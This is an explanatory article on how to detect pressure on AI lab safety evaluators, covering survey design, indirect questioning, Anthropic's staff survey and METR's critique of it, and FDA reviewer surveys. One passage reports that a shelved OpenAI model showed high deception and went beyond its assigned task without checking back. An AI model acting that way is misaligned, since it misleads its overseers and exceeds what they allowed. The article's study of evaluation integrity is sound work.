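# Detecting pressure on safety evaluators inside AI labs: confidential surveys, indirect questions and exit interviews

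## What pressure on a safety evaluation is, and why staff conceal it

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test new models for danger before releasing them. These safety evaluations might test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a well-defended computer network, or deceive the people it works for. Most evaluators work for the company that wants to sell the model, and a bad result can delay its launch.

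Pressure here means an attempt by someone with power over an evaluator, or an incentive set by the organisation, to make a finding milder or a sign-off earlier than the evidence warrants. Sign-off is the formal statement that an evaluation is complete and that others may rely on its result. It is hard to find out how often pressure happens because the people who know have reasons to keep quiet. Social scientists face the same problem when they ask about drug use, vote buying and other things people hide, and they have developed survey formats and interview methods to deal with it.

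### From test to sign-off

Labs differ in their procedures, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one in detail. The company starts with automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. Staff compile the scores, with notes on interpreting them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which involves slower work such as laboratory studies, or red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model to find its weaknesses.

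If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, describes the planned protections, how well they work and what risk remains. The panel then recommends release, asks for more testing of the protections, or finds them insufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. The evaluator signs off first, so everyone who signs off later depends on what the evaluator wrote.

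The written finding also has readers outside the company. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, the company documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and records its assessments in a formal Model Report. The procedure is still changing. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A month later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides the checks among research, internal use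 and external release. Each added checkpoint is another chance to catch a dangerous model, but also another deadline that a slow evaluation can miss.

### Where pressure can enter

The most obvious form of pressure is giving evaluators less time to test. A short test of a model's dangerous abilities is more likely to underestimate them than to overestimate them. OpenAI treats any one-off measurement of what a model can do as a lower bound, since better prompts and tools may bring out more. An evaluator with five days will usually find less than one with five weeks, so the model will look safer even if nobody alters the results.

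Narrowing the scope works in a similar way. OpenAI's procedure calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and for giving it the best supporting software available. If a team drops either element to save effort, the score falls. Narrowing can also start earlier, when someone decides that a new model is only a small update and needs no full evaluation.

Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to decide, after a bad score, that the score was acceptable. But OpenAI's determinations also reflect "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. Some judgment is necessary because a broken test should not decide anything, but it also leaves room for someone senior to argue an evaluator out of a result. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them,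 provided that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, that OpenAI admits the change publicly, and that its protections stay stronger than the rival's. Openly relaxing safeguards under such conditions does not in itself put pressure on evaluators, but moving the threshold after seeing the score, with no new evidence to justify the move, does.

Wording is harder to check. A summary of the same table of scores can say "the model gives novices substantial help" or "the model gives some help in limited settings," and people who read only the summary will get a different impression from each.

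Repeated requests to "look again" are perhaps the easiest form of pressure to defend, since checking a surprising result is good practice. But rechecking only the bad results biases the evaluation. Suppose a dangerous model has an 80% chance of exceeding the threshold on each independent run, so a single run clears it 20% of the time. If a manager asks for another run after every bad result, up to three runs in all, and the team reports the first good one, the chance of clearing the model rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. This bias comes from the stopping rule, even if the team conducts every run honestly.

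These forms of pressure differ in who applies it and how openly. An explicit instruction ("take that paragraph out") comes from a specific person at a specific time, and a witness can confirm it. Felt pressure depends on how an evaluator interprets a situation. For example, a director asks twice in one day when the report will be ready, and the evaluator concludes that a long list of problems would be unwelcome. The director may have meant that, or may have wanted to book a meeting. Some incentives create pressure without anyone saying anything. An evaluator who holds shares in the company loses money if a delayed launch lowers their value, and one whose colleagues have worked towards a date for months knows how badly a late objection will affect them.

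Reporting lines are among these silent incentives because they determine who decides an evaluator's pay and promotion. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. The company called the change streamlining ahead of a stock market listing, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for these risks all report to its head of safety. An evaluator who reports to a head of safety is in a different position from one who reports to the head of a product.

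Premature sign-off means declaring a test or audit step complete before the required work is done. Pressure can cause it, but the two should be distinguished, because tired or careless people sign off early without being pressured, and some people under heavy pressure refuse to.

### What is publicly known about AI labs

In the best-known case, from spring 2024, three people told the Washington Post that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to speed through a new testing protocol for GPT-4 Omni to meet company leaders' May launch date. They asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, according to the Post's account, which the Sun Journal carried. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The company squeezed the tests into a single week, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes one source as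 saying "We basically failed at the process". A member of the preparedness team conceded that the timing had been tight and said the team was rethinking its approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. The sources complained about the speed of the work, which is less serious than an order to falsify a result.

A year later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time again. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reported that the time had fallen from months to days, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* added that testers had had six months for GPT-4 in 2023. All of this coverage relies on the Financial Times investigation, so the number of reports does not strengthen the evidence. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) noted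 that the investigation drew on eight people. Shorter testing does not by itself prove pressure, because automation can make a test faster without making it worse, but the same eight people also described the testing as less thorough.

By late 2026, the worry had widened from hurried tests to the models themselves. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for the news site Axios. The sources said that many employees of the two labs no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Researchers and other staff told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to a delay it had accepted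 for security reasons. Fear of what executives will do with a finding is a likely reason for an evaluator to feel pressured, but it doesn't show that anyone pressured them, and Mills did not set out to count evaluators who had been pressured.

In one public case, however, unwelcome findings did reach management and stop a commercial release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had shown high levels of deception and a readiness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. The concerns came from the company's own researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). But the announcement came one day before AI executives were due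 to meet President Trump, amid a wider push in the industry to slow down, so incentives that week may have favoured caution more than usual. And if someone had successfully softened the findings, the model would have launched as normal and newspapers would have had no case to report.

None of these accounts measures the prevalence of pressure, meaning the share of staff who face it, because "three people" or "two dozen sources" is a count without a group size. People who talk to reporters are also self-selected, and probably more worried than their colleagues. An internal complaints channel has the same defect. OpenAI lets any employee report suspected breaches of its Preparedness Framework and promises to investigate, but an absence of reports could mean that nothing is wrong or that nobody dares to report. Estimating prevalence requires asking the whole team.

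### Four conditions for a false answer

Asking the whole team brings its own problem. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, study the gap between true and reported rates that arises because people fear or dislike giving the true answer. They write it as

δ = π − π*,

where π* is the true prevalence, π is the prevalence that direct answers suggest, and δ is the sensitivity bias. When people hide something, δ is negative, and its size is the true prevalence multiplied by the share of affected people who deny it. Take a team of 40 in which 12 people, or 30%, have come under pressure. If a third of those 12 answer "no", the survey finds 8 cases, or 20%, and the bias is minus 10 percentage points. If the same four people leave the question blank, the survey finds 8 cases among 36 answers, about 22%. Silence distorts the result almost as much as lying does.

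In their theory, a respondent's answer shows this bias if and only if four conditions all hold. Each condition concerns what the respondent believes, and those beliefs may be wrong.

First, the respondent must have someone in mind when answering. An evaluator answering an employer's survey would most obviously think of the line manager, the executive who wants the launch, and whoever in the personnel department will read the results. Teammates also count, and so does the evaluator, because Blair and colleagues allow that a person can be their own audience. Someone who gave in to pressure and signed early may not want to admit it even in private.

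The evaluator must also believe that this person could learn the answer, at least approximately, which is easy to believe in a small team. A results table broken down by office and length of service may isolate a single evaluator, and a comment about a particular test may identify its author to anyone who worked on it. Even without such details, if five of a manager's six evaluators report pressure, the manager can infer that any one of them probably did.

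Next, the respondent must think that this person prefers a certain answer. A manager would presumably prefer to read that there was no pressure. But in a lab where many staff fear that releases are going ahead too fast, colleagues may welcome a report of pressure, and an evaluator who wants to stop a launch has a motive to exaggerate it. Most of the concern is rightly about hidden pressure, but staff can also overreport it.

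Finally, the respondent must expect the wrong answer to have bad consequences. Blair and colleagues list employers, along with governments and armed groups, among the authorities whom respondents may fear, and remark that respondents then worry more about what is safe to say than about what is socially desirable. An evaluator might fear a poor performance review, exclusion from the next important test, or dismissal. The 2024 sources' fear of retaliation suggests that at least some staff have such worries. An honest "yes" can also harm other people, for example by setting off an investigation of a well-liked team leader.

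All four conditions are necessary, so removing any one should remove the bias. An employer can do little about the third, because staff will guess what managers want to hear whatever the managers tell them. It can do more about who can see an answer (the second condition) and who can punish it (the fourth).

The size of this bias among AI evaluators is unknown. Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with one indirect method across three decades of studies, mostly on political subjects. The typical bias was below 10 percentage points, and close to zero for questions about prejudice, but they found signs that people underreport vote buying and criticism of authoritarian regimes. An employee reporting on a boss seems more like a citizen reporting on such a regime than a voter talking to a pollster about prejudice, so a lab should not assume its own bias is as small as the average. However,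 this analogy is only weak evidence of how large the bias would be.

### Ways of asking

A survey is anonymous if nobody, including its operator, can trace an answer to a person. It is confidential if the operator could trace answers but promises not to reveal who gave them. Employers often don't distinguish between the two. A questionnaire that reaches each employee through a personal link is normally confidential at best, even if the invitation calls it anonymous, and a technically skilled evaluator will know that. One remedy is an outside holder, an independent body that collects and keeps the raw answers so the employer never has them.

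Researchers also choose between direct and indirect questions. A direct question might be "In the past year, did anyone with authority over you ask you to soften a finding?" An indirect question hides each person's answer but still lets the researcher estimate the rate in the group. It is meant to give respondents plausible deniability. A recorded "yes" could have arisen by chance or from the survey's design, so it does not prove what the respondent meant, even if the employer obtains the file with names attached.

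Five tools follow from these choices:

- A confidential direct survey asks the question outright and relies on a promise, or on an outside holder, to protect the person who answers.
- In randomized response, the respondent uses a private chance device, such as a die that nobody else sees, which decides how to answer.
- In a list experiment, respondents say only how many items on a list apply to them, and the researcher compares people whose list included the sensitive item with people whose list did not.
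- Hard garbling leaves the chance to the survey system, which records a fixed share of answers as "yes" whatever the respondents said.
- A structured exit interview puts the same prepared questions to each person who leaves, when the employer has less power over them, though a non-disparagement agreement can extend that power past the last day.

The three indirect formats protect respondents but give less precise estimates. Blair and colleagues describe a trade-off in which indirect questions may be less biased than direct ones, but their results vary more from sample to sample. The usual measure of that variation is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that is due to chance. A national pollster can shrink it by interviewing another thousand people, but a lab with thirty evaluators can't survey more than thirty.

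## Writing questions that capture pressure

A lab has so few evaluators to survey that each question needs to mean the same thing to all of them. They will interpret "Have you experienced pressure?" differently. An evaluator whose director told her to delete a paragraph may answer "no" because she thinks of it as editing, while a colleague who noticed some impatience in a meeting answers "yes". The survey then records only the milder event.

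Answers to a survey question can be counted when the question specifies an act, a period, a source and the respondent's own role. The act should be something a bystander could have seen or heard, such as a request to shorten a test. The period should ideally cover one evaluation, from the first test to the release decision, because people probably remember a launch more clearly than a set of calendar months. The options for the source might include a line manager, an executive, someone from the product team or another evaluator. They should also include "nobody in particular", since a deadline can put pressure on people without anyone mentioning it.

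A respondent may have been the target of pressure, witnessed it or given in to it, and a question that combines these roles distorts the count. Suppose a product director, in a meeting with six evaluators, asks one of them to soften a finding. If a survey asks the whole team of 30 whether they have "seen or experienced" such a request, the six evaluators will say yes, which is 20% of the team. Only one person, about 3%, was the target, and if she refused, nobody gave in. The 20% figure is accurate, but a reader who sees only that figure will probably picture six separate incidents.

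Pressure is defined partly as pushing a finding below what the evidence warrants, which is hard to turn into a survey question. A manager who asks for milder wording may be right that the draft overstated the result, and a survey can't settle whether it did. It can ask whether the manager gave a technical reason, which is at least a fact about the conversation, although a manager determined to soften a finding can usually think of one.

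### Acts, feelings and excuses

Asking about acts also helps because people excuse their own conduct. In 2012, three behavioural scientists at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and MIT reported a survey of American academic psychologists about ten questionable research practices, such as stopping data collection early because they had found the result they hoped for. Psychologists who admitted a practice mostly defended it, with an average rating of 1.70 on a scale from 0 (indefensible) to 2 (defensible). But when 504 of the participants later rated the same practices in general, they considered them indefensible overall. An evaluator could therefore sincerely answer "no" to "Did you sign off improperly?" and "yes" to "Did you sign off while required work was unfinished?"

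When a question calls for a judgement, the answer also reflects what the respondent already believes. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, asked technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work in March 2026 about twice as valuable as it would otherwise have been. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects they had in mind earlier findings of a gap between perceived and actual gains. Similarly, an evaluator who has read newspaper reports about rushed testing may see pressure in an email that a colleague would find routine.

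Still, a survey that left out feelings would miss unspoken incentives, because they involve no request that anyone could report. A sensible compromise is to ask mostly about acts, add a question about what people held back and why, and report the answers to that question separately.

The answer scale also affects how much people admit. The same three researchers gave 133 people at a conference of behavioural scientists a list of 25 questionable practices. Those who could answer only "yes" or "no" admitted to 3.8 practices on average, while those who could choose between "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" and "frequently" admitted to 6.0. People who had done something once or twice apparently answered "no" when they had only two options. Changing the wording of an item from "Falsifying data" to "I have falsified data" made no difference. A lab should therefore offer at least "never",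 "once" and "more than once", and keep the same scale from one survey to the next, because a change of scale alone could look like a rise in pressure.

### Eight questions for an evaluation team

The questions below assume an opening line that names the model and the dates. Each question should include "I was not in a position to know" and "I prefer not to answer" as options. Any answer other than "never" should lead to the list of sources.

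| Question | What a "yes" can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone with authority over you ask you to finish a test in less time than the written plan allowed? | Someone shortened the test after the plan existed. | Whether the test got worse. Automation may have saved the time. |
| Did anyone ask you to drop or shrink a planned test without giving a technical reason? | The evaluator received a request to narrow the scope and no explanation for it. | Whether a sound reason existed that the evaluator never heard. |
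| Did anyone ask you to describe a result more mildly when the result itself had not changed? | Someone tried to soften the wording of a finding. | Whether the first draft overstated the result. |
| Did anyone ask you to repeat a test because the result looked bad? | Unwelcome results received extra checks. | Whether a surprisingly good result would have received the same checks. |
| Did you sign off a test while work that the plan required was still unfinished? | Premature sign-off, by the respondent's own account. | The cause, unless a second question offers a request, a deadline, an oversight and the evaluator's own judgement as reasons. |
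| Did you leave out or tone down a concern because you expected a bad reaction? | Fear of a reaction made a report milder, with or without a request. | Whether anyone would have reacted badly. |
| Did you see or hear anyone make a request of this kind to another evaluator? | People other than the target know about the request. | The number of incidents, since several witnesses may report the same one. |
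| Did anyone ask you to make a finding sound more serious than you thought the evidence supported? | Someone pushed in the opposite direction. | Whether the finding deserved the stronger wording. |

The last question is included for fairness. A survey that asks only about softening assumes that all distortion goes in one direction, and managers could reasonably dismiss it as a search for complaints. A lab doesn't need to ask whether someone moved a threshold after seeing the score, because comparing the plan with the final report will show that. It may want to borrow question wording from auditing and medicine so that it can compare its figures with theirs.

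### What respondents want to protect

Answering the questions about requests can mean accusing someone powerful, while answering the one about premature sign-off can mean confessing, so they need different protection. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, separate three reasons for giving a false answer: fear of material consequences such as losing a job, fear of other people's opinion, and reluctance to think badly of oneself. Anonymity can help with the first two but not the third.

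False denials of misconduct can be very common. In one study that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, researchers checked Ugandan businesses' answers against external records and found that 85% of those that had evaded tax denied it. People seldom claimed to have done something they had not. If evaluators behave similarly, the share who admit to signing off early is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the true share. The comparison is weaker for evaluators who only received a request, since they have done nothing wrong, though they may still fear the person they would be accusing.

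Forgiving wording is meant to make it easier for respondents to admit what they did. The question opens with a short preamble saying that behaviour varies or blaming outside circumstances. For an evaluation team, the preamble might read, "Test plans often change close to a launch, for good reasons and bad ones." Bursztyn and colleagues advise keeping preambles under 25 words and leaving out moral terms like "responsible".

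The evidence for forgiving wording is mixed. Some studies found that it produced more admissions about sexual behaviour or slightly more accurate reports of voting. Another study, covering four sensitive subjects including drunk driving and infidelity, found no consistent effect. Forgiving wording can also backfire by drawing attention to the subject's sensitivity, or by hinting that everyone behaves this way and that the researcher expects a "yes". A forgiving preamble seems worth trying on the question about premature sign-off. There is less reason to use one on the questions about managers, where respondents probably worry about retaliation.

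Promises of anonymity carry a similar risk. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that heavy emphasis on privacy can make respondents suspicious, and that people may not take the promise seriously. A plain description of who will hold the answers is likely to work better than repeated reassurances on the first page.

### Asking about colleagues

Another way to avoid asking respondents for a confession is to ask what other people have experienced. Bursztyn and colleagues cite election research in which voters' reports about their social circle predicted results better than reports about their own intentions. They caution that there is little evidence on how well the method works for sensitive behaviour. Respondents need to know the group's members well, and people can misjudge even their peers.

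In a small team, the greater danger is counting one event many times. If a survey asks 30 evaluators whether they know of *anyone* on the team who has received a request to soften a finding, a single well-known case can produce 29 "yes" answers. The survey can largely avoid this by asking each evaluator how many of the five colleagues they work with most closely have received such a request. The 30 evaluators then report on 150 colleagues in total, counting repeats, and each evaluator is counted five times on average. If one evaluator has received a request, this produces about 5 reports in 150, or 3.3%, which matches the true rate of one in 30. The estimate will be too high if that evaluator works closely with unusually many people, and too low if she told nobody.

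The size of the group a question asks about also affects how bad that group looks. In the 2012 survey, psychologists had more doubts about research at other institutions than about their own collaborators' work. But there are far more researchers at other institutions, so a respondent is more likely to have come across at least one doubtful case among them.

Questions about colleagues also raise an ethical problem. An evaluator who reports a colleague's experience puts that colleague at risk without giving them a say. If the team is small enough for managers to guess who works with whom, even a count of these reports can reveal who was involved. Questions about colleagues are therefore better as a check on questions about respondents' own experiences than as a substitute for them. If almost nobody reports receiving a request but many say close colleagues received one, likely explanations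 include fear of reporting one's own experience and gossip about other people's.

### Rewarding truthful answers

The psychologists' survey put guesses about other people to a further use. Its authors used a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec devised in 2004 for questions where nobody can check the answers. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In simplified form, the score for an answer is

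ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share),

where the predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose everyone predicts that 20% of a team will say "yes", and 30% do. Each "yes" earns ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.41, and each "no" earns ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or about −0.13.

The method relies on people treating their own experience as a clue to what is common. An evaluator who has been asked to soften a finding will tend to think such requests happen more often than her colleagues suppose, so she expects more people to answer "yes" than her colleagues predict. An evaluator who has never been asked expects the same of "no". Both therefore expect the truthful answer to score better.

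The researchers emailed 5,964 psychologists, and 2,155 responded. Because the survey was anonymous, they couldn't pay individuals according to their scores, so they gave money to charity instead. They told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, and gave the other group no such incentive. Admissions of stopping data collection early rose from 15.6% without the incentive to 22.5% with it. Admissions of presenting an unexpected finding as a prediction rose from 27.0% to 35.0%. Only those two differences remained statistically significant after a correction for testing ten practices. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, but there were so few that the difference could be due to chance.

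The survey also produced three estimates of how common each practice was. The first was the share of respondents who admitted to it, and the second was their average guess at the share of psychologists who did it. The third was the admission rate divided by the respondents' guess at the share of offenders who would admit it. If 10% admitted to a practice and respondents guessed that half of offenders would, the third estimate would be 20%. For falsifying data, the geometric mean of the three estimates was 9%, several times the admission rate. That 9% depends heavily on guesses, and psychologists may be wrong about how often their colleagues cheat.

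An AI lab would struggle to copy the scoring. In a team of 30, one changed answer moves the actual share by more than three percentage points, so much of the score would depend on luck. Complicated rewards can also confuse people, and evaluators who already distrust their employer may wonder how it could score their truthfulness without knowing who they are. A request to tell the truth is easy to add and may still be worth keeping. The psychologists in the incentive group received both a request and a reason to tell the truth, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

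### How Anthropic surveyed 16 employees

An internal survey at the AI lab Anthropic shows how much wording and follow-up can matter. It measured opinions about a model, not pressure on evaluators, but its result affected a safety decision, and the employer both asked the questions and interpreted the answers.

In early 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher, which would cross a safety threshold. The model had done so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether three months of improvements to the model's tools and supporting software had a more than 50% chance of making it a replacement for such a researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model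 could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the last five because several of them had given other answers that seemed to contradict this one. Some, for instance, doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It published the original split in the system card, which describes the model's tests, but summarised the result there as 0 of 16. In its later risk report, Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

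In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quoted an early criticism of the survey by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticized the survey in more detail in May 2026. Anthropic had given METR the questions and an account of the follow-ups.

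METR considered the answer options a significant problem because the lowest one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all thought it was zero, even though a 40% chance would not justify calling the risk very low.

The survey's framing was a lesser concern. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is its name for a stricter level of safeguards) and told staff at the start that their answers were a main input to "ruling out or in ASL-4". The table containing the most important question had a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it was acceptable to state the purpose, but thought it plausible that the title and opening nudged employees towards ruling the level out, and that the heading led them to understate what the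 model could do.

METR also rated the follow-ups a minor issue, because employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. Following up with only one side creates a bias even without pressure. Suppose, in an invented example with the same totals, that four of the 16 employees believe the model could replace a researcher, but one of them misreads the question and ticks "unlikely". Two others misread it and tick "likely", so the survey shows five employees on the "likely" side and eleven on the other. If the company calls only the five, it corrects two mistakes and counts three believers, but misses the fourth, who is among the eleven it didn't call.

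One of the five employees never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR said an accurate summary would have been that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review, but removed it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

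METR had seen only summaries of Anthropic's follow-ups with its staff, and it had no reason to think they had put strong pressure on anyone. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it relied on other evidence for this, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original risk report alone. METR was not fully independent of Anthropic, which had the right to veto publication of the review, although it removed nothing.

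A neutral version of the survey would have a title such as "Claude Opus 4.6 and research work" and would ask for a probability from 0 to 100%. METR suggested either asking for a probability or adding the option "Very unlikely", meaning below 1%. It also recommended a larger sample and more detail on how long each participant had used the model. The question about missing abilities could be paired with one about which parts of an entry-level researcher's job the model already does well. To clear up misunderstandings, the company could put the same scripted questions to all 16 participants, or choose whom to call by a rule that applies whichever way they answered. An employee who answered "unlikely" but reported a productivity gain of several hundred per cent would then get a call too. The company would publish the first, revised and missing answers separately.

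Anthropic published the results of its next survey, on the model Claude Mythos Preview, without any follow-up, which avoided the one-sided correction. Of 18 participants, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of further work. But Anthropic said it suspected these numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had the time before.

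Repairs of this kind are harder to make in a survey about pressure. If a lab calls the evaluators who reported being asked to soften a finding, they learn that it knows who they are, and fewer evaluators will probably report such requests in the next survey. If the survey is anonymous, nobody can call them. Survey writers therefore have to find misunderstandings beforehand, for example by asking a few former evaluators to answer a draft aloud and explain what they took each question to mean.

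## Confidential direct surveys in medicine, auditing and engineering

Several professions have asked their own members directly about pressure, promising confidentiality but using no randomising device to mask individual answers. The most useful surveys for an AI lab cover people who judge whether something is safe or true while someone else hopes for a favourable answer. These surveys give a rough idea of how often professionals admit to being pressured, and some are old enough to show what the people in charge did with the results.

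### Drug reviewers at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Reviewers at its drug centre study a company's data and recommend approval or refusal. Since 1992, companies have paid fees to speed up this work, and the agency has worked to deadlines. By 2002 it aimed to decide 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within ten.

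The drug centre's director asked for an outside review of how well the process worked. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, carried it out and published the results in *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003). Investigators estimated that 846 reviewers were eligible for their web survey, and 401 (47%) replied.

One question was whether reviewers had "ever been pressured to approve or recommend approval" for a new drug "despite reservations about" its safety, effectiveness or quality. Of those who replied, 18% (about 72 people) said yes.

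The question is about as close as any published survey comes to what an AI lab would want to ask, but it has weaknesses. "Ever" covers a whole career, so a yes could refer to the previous month or to 1985. The question doesn't define pressure or ask who applied it. The respondents also included 46 project managers, who coordinate reviews and don't evaluate the data, and 23 senior reviewers, such as division directors, who could apply pressure themselves. The rate among primary reviewers alone might have been higher.

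The inspector general's office called the survey anonymous and did not collect the addresses of respondents' computers. But the drug centre hosted the questionnaire on its own internal network, and the office conceded that some people may not have responded because they doubted the survey was anonymous. Because responses were anonymous, the office also could not compare those who replied with those who didn't.

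The office also had results from a survey that the drug centre mailed to a random sample of 188 reviewers in September 2000. Of the 72% who replied, a third did not feel comfortable expressing a differing opinion. This makes the later figure of 18% more believable, though discomfort is a much wider category than pressure to approve a drug.

The investigators also read the files on all 15 drugs with new active ingredients that the centre approved in fiscal year 2001, and found only one documented disagreement. This does not necessarily contradict the survey, because a reviewer who gives in to pressure may never write the disagreement down. The sample also included no rejected drugs, and disputes over those might have ended differently. A better check would have compared reviewers' early drafts with their final recommendations.

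The office interpreted the 18% as a sign of overwork. It reported the figure in one sentence, in a passage about how deadlines discourage people from raising scientific disputes, and left it out of the executive summary. The office wrote that it had no evidence of a danger to public health and had not looked for any. It recommended clearer guidance on handling disputes and suggested that the FDA consider adding a month or two to some deadlines. None of its recommendations dealt with managers who press a reviewer to approve a particular drug. The FDA broadly agreed with the recommendations. A new law was already bringing in fees, which the centre expected would fund almost 300 more staff.

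Officials presenting the findings in March 2003 emphasised that reviewers and drug companies had confidence in the FDA's decisions, according to California Healthline's *Some FDA Scientists Felt Pressured To Approve Prescription Drugs, Survey Finds*. Most reviewers did, but 36% were only somewhat confident, or not confident at all, that final decisions adequately assessed a drug's safety, according to *FDA Scientists Issued Early Warnings on Drug Approvals*, a press release from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a campaign group for government staff. PEER obtained the full results through a freedom of information request and released them in late 2004, when a senior FDA scientist's criticism of the agency was in the news. The release described the survey as previously unpublished, although the 18% figure had been published more than a year and a half earlier.

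### The same question four years later

In 2006 PEER and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that campaigns against political interference in research, sent their own survey to 5,918 FDA scientists. They added the inspector general's question about pressure to the survey for the 1,303 in the drug centre. *UCS 2006 Food and Drug Administration Survey* reports that 219 of these scientists answered the additional questions, and 19% said yes to the one about pressure.

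Reviewers could have exaggerated to please a campaign group or kept quiet for fear of a government investigator, so the similar results, 18% and 19%, are some reassurance that the sponsors did not much affect the answers. However, only 17% of the drug centre's staff replied in 2006, compared with 47% in 2002, so the similar percentages could also come from two different mixes of people.

The comparison is much weaker evidence that pressure had stayed the same. With samples of this size, the standard error of the difference between the two results is about three percentage points, so a moderate rise or fall could have gone unnoticed. The question also asked whether respondents had "ever" been pressured, so someone pressured in 1999 would truthfully answer yes in both surveys, even if nobody had pressured a reviewer since. An AI lab that wants to know whether a reform has worked needs to ask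 about a recent evaluation.

Answers to other questions did change. The share of reviewers with no confidence at all that the centre's final decisions adequately assessed a drug's safety rose from 5% to 12%. Sampling error would not easily explain a rise that large, but unhappy staff may have been more willing to reply to a campaign group's survey.

### How wording changes the rate

The main questionnaire from 2006 produced different rates for explicit and implicit pressure. The Union of Concerned Scientists and PEER's *2006 UCS and PEER Survey of U.S. Food and Drug Administration Scientists* (2006) asked whether decision makers had explicitly asked respondents to give incomplete, inaccurate or misleading information to the public, industry, the media or senior officials. Of 986 people who answered, 163, or 17%, said this had happened at least seldom. The next question asked whether respondents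 *felt* that decision makers implicitly expected it of them, and 204 of 978 people, or 21%, said yes. The two rates are closer than one might expect. Most of the people who felt such an expectation may also have received a request, although the published totals can't confirm this.

A third question, closer to the work of an AI evaluator, was whether anyone had asked the respondent, "for non-scientific reasons, to inappropriately exclude or alter technical information" or the respondent's own conclusions in one of the agency's scientific documents. Ten people answered frequently, 59 occasionally and 76 seldom, for a total of 145 out of 965, or 15%. Another 178 ticked "not applicable", presumably because many of them didn't write such documents. Without them the rate is 18%. According to a note on the questionnaire, the percentages leave these people out, but the printed percentages include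 them. An AI lab surveying a mixed team would also have to decide whether to include "not applicable" answers, and it should publish the counts so that readers can work out both rates.

Questions about other people's experience gave much higher figures. About 47% of respondents knew of cases in which commercial interests had inappropriately induced, or tried to induce, the agency to reverse or change a decision, though many of them could have heard about the same few drugs.

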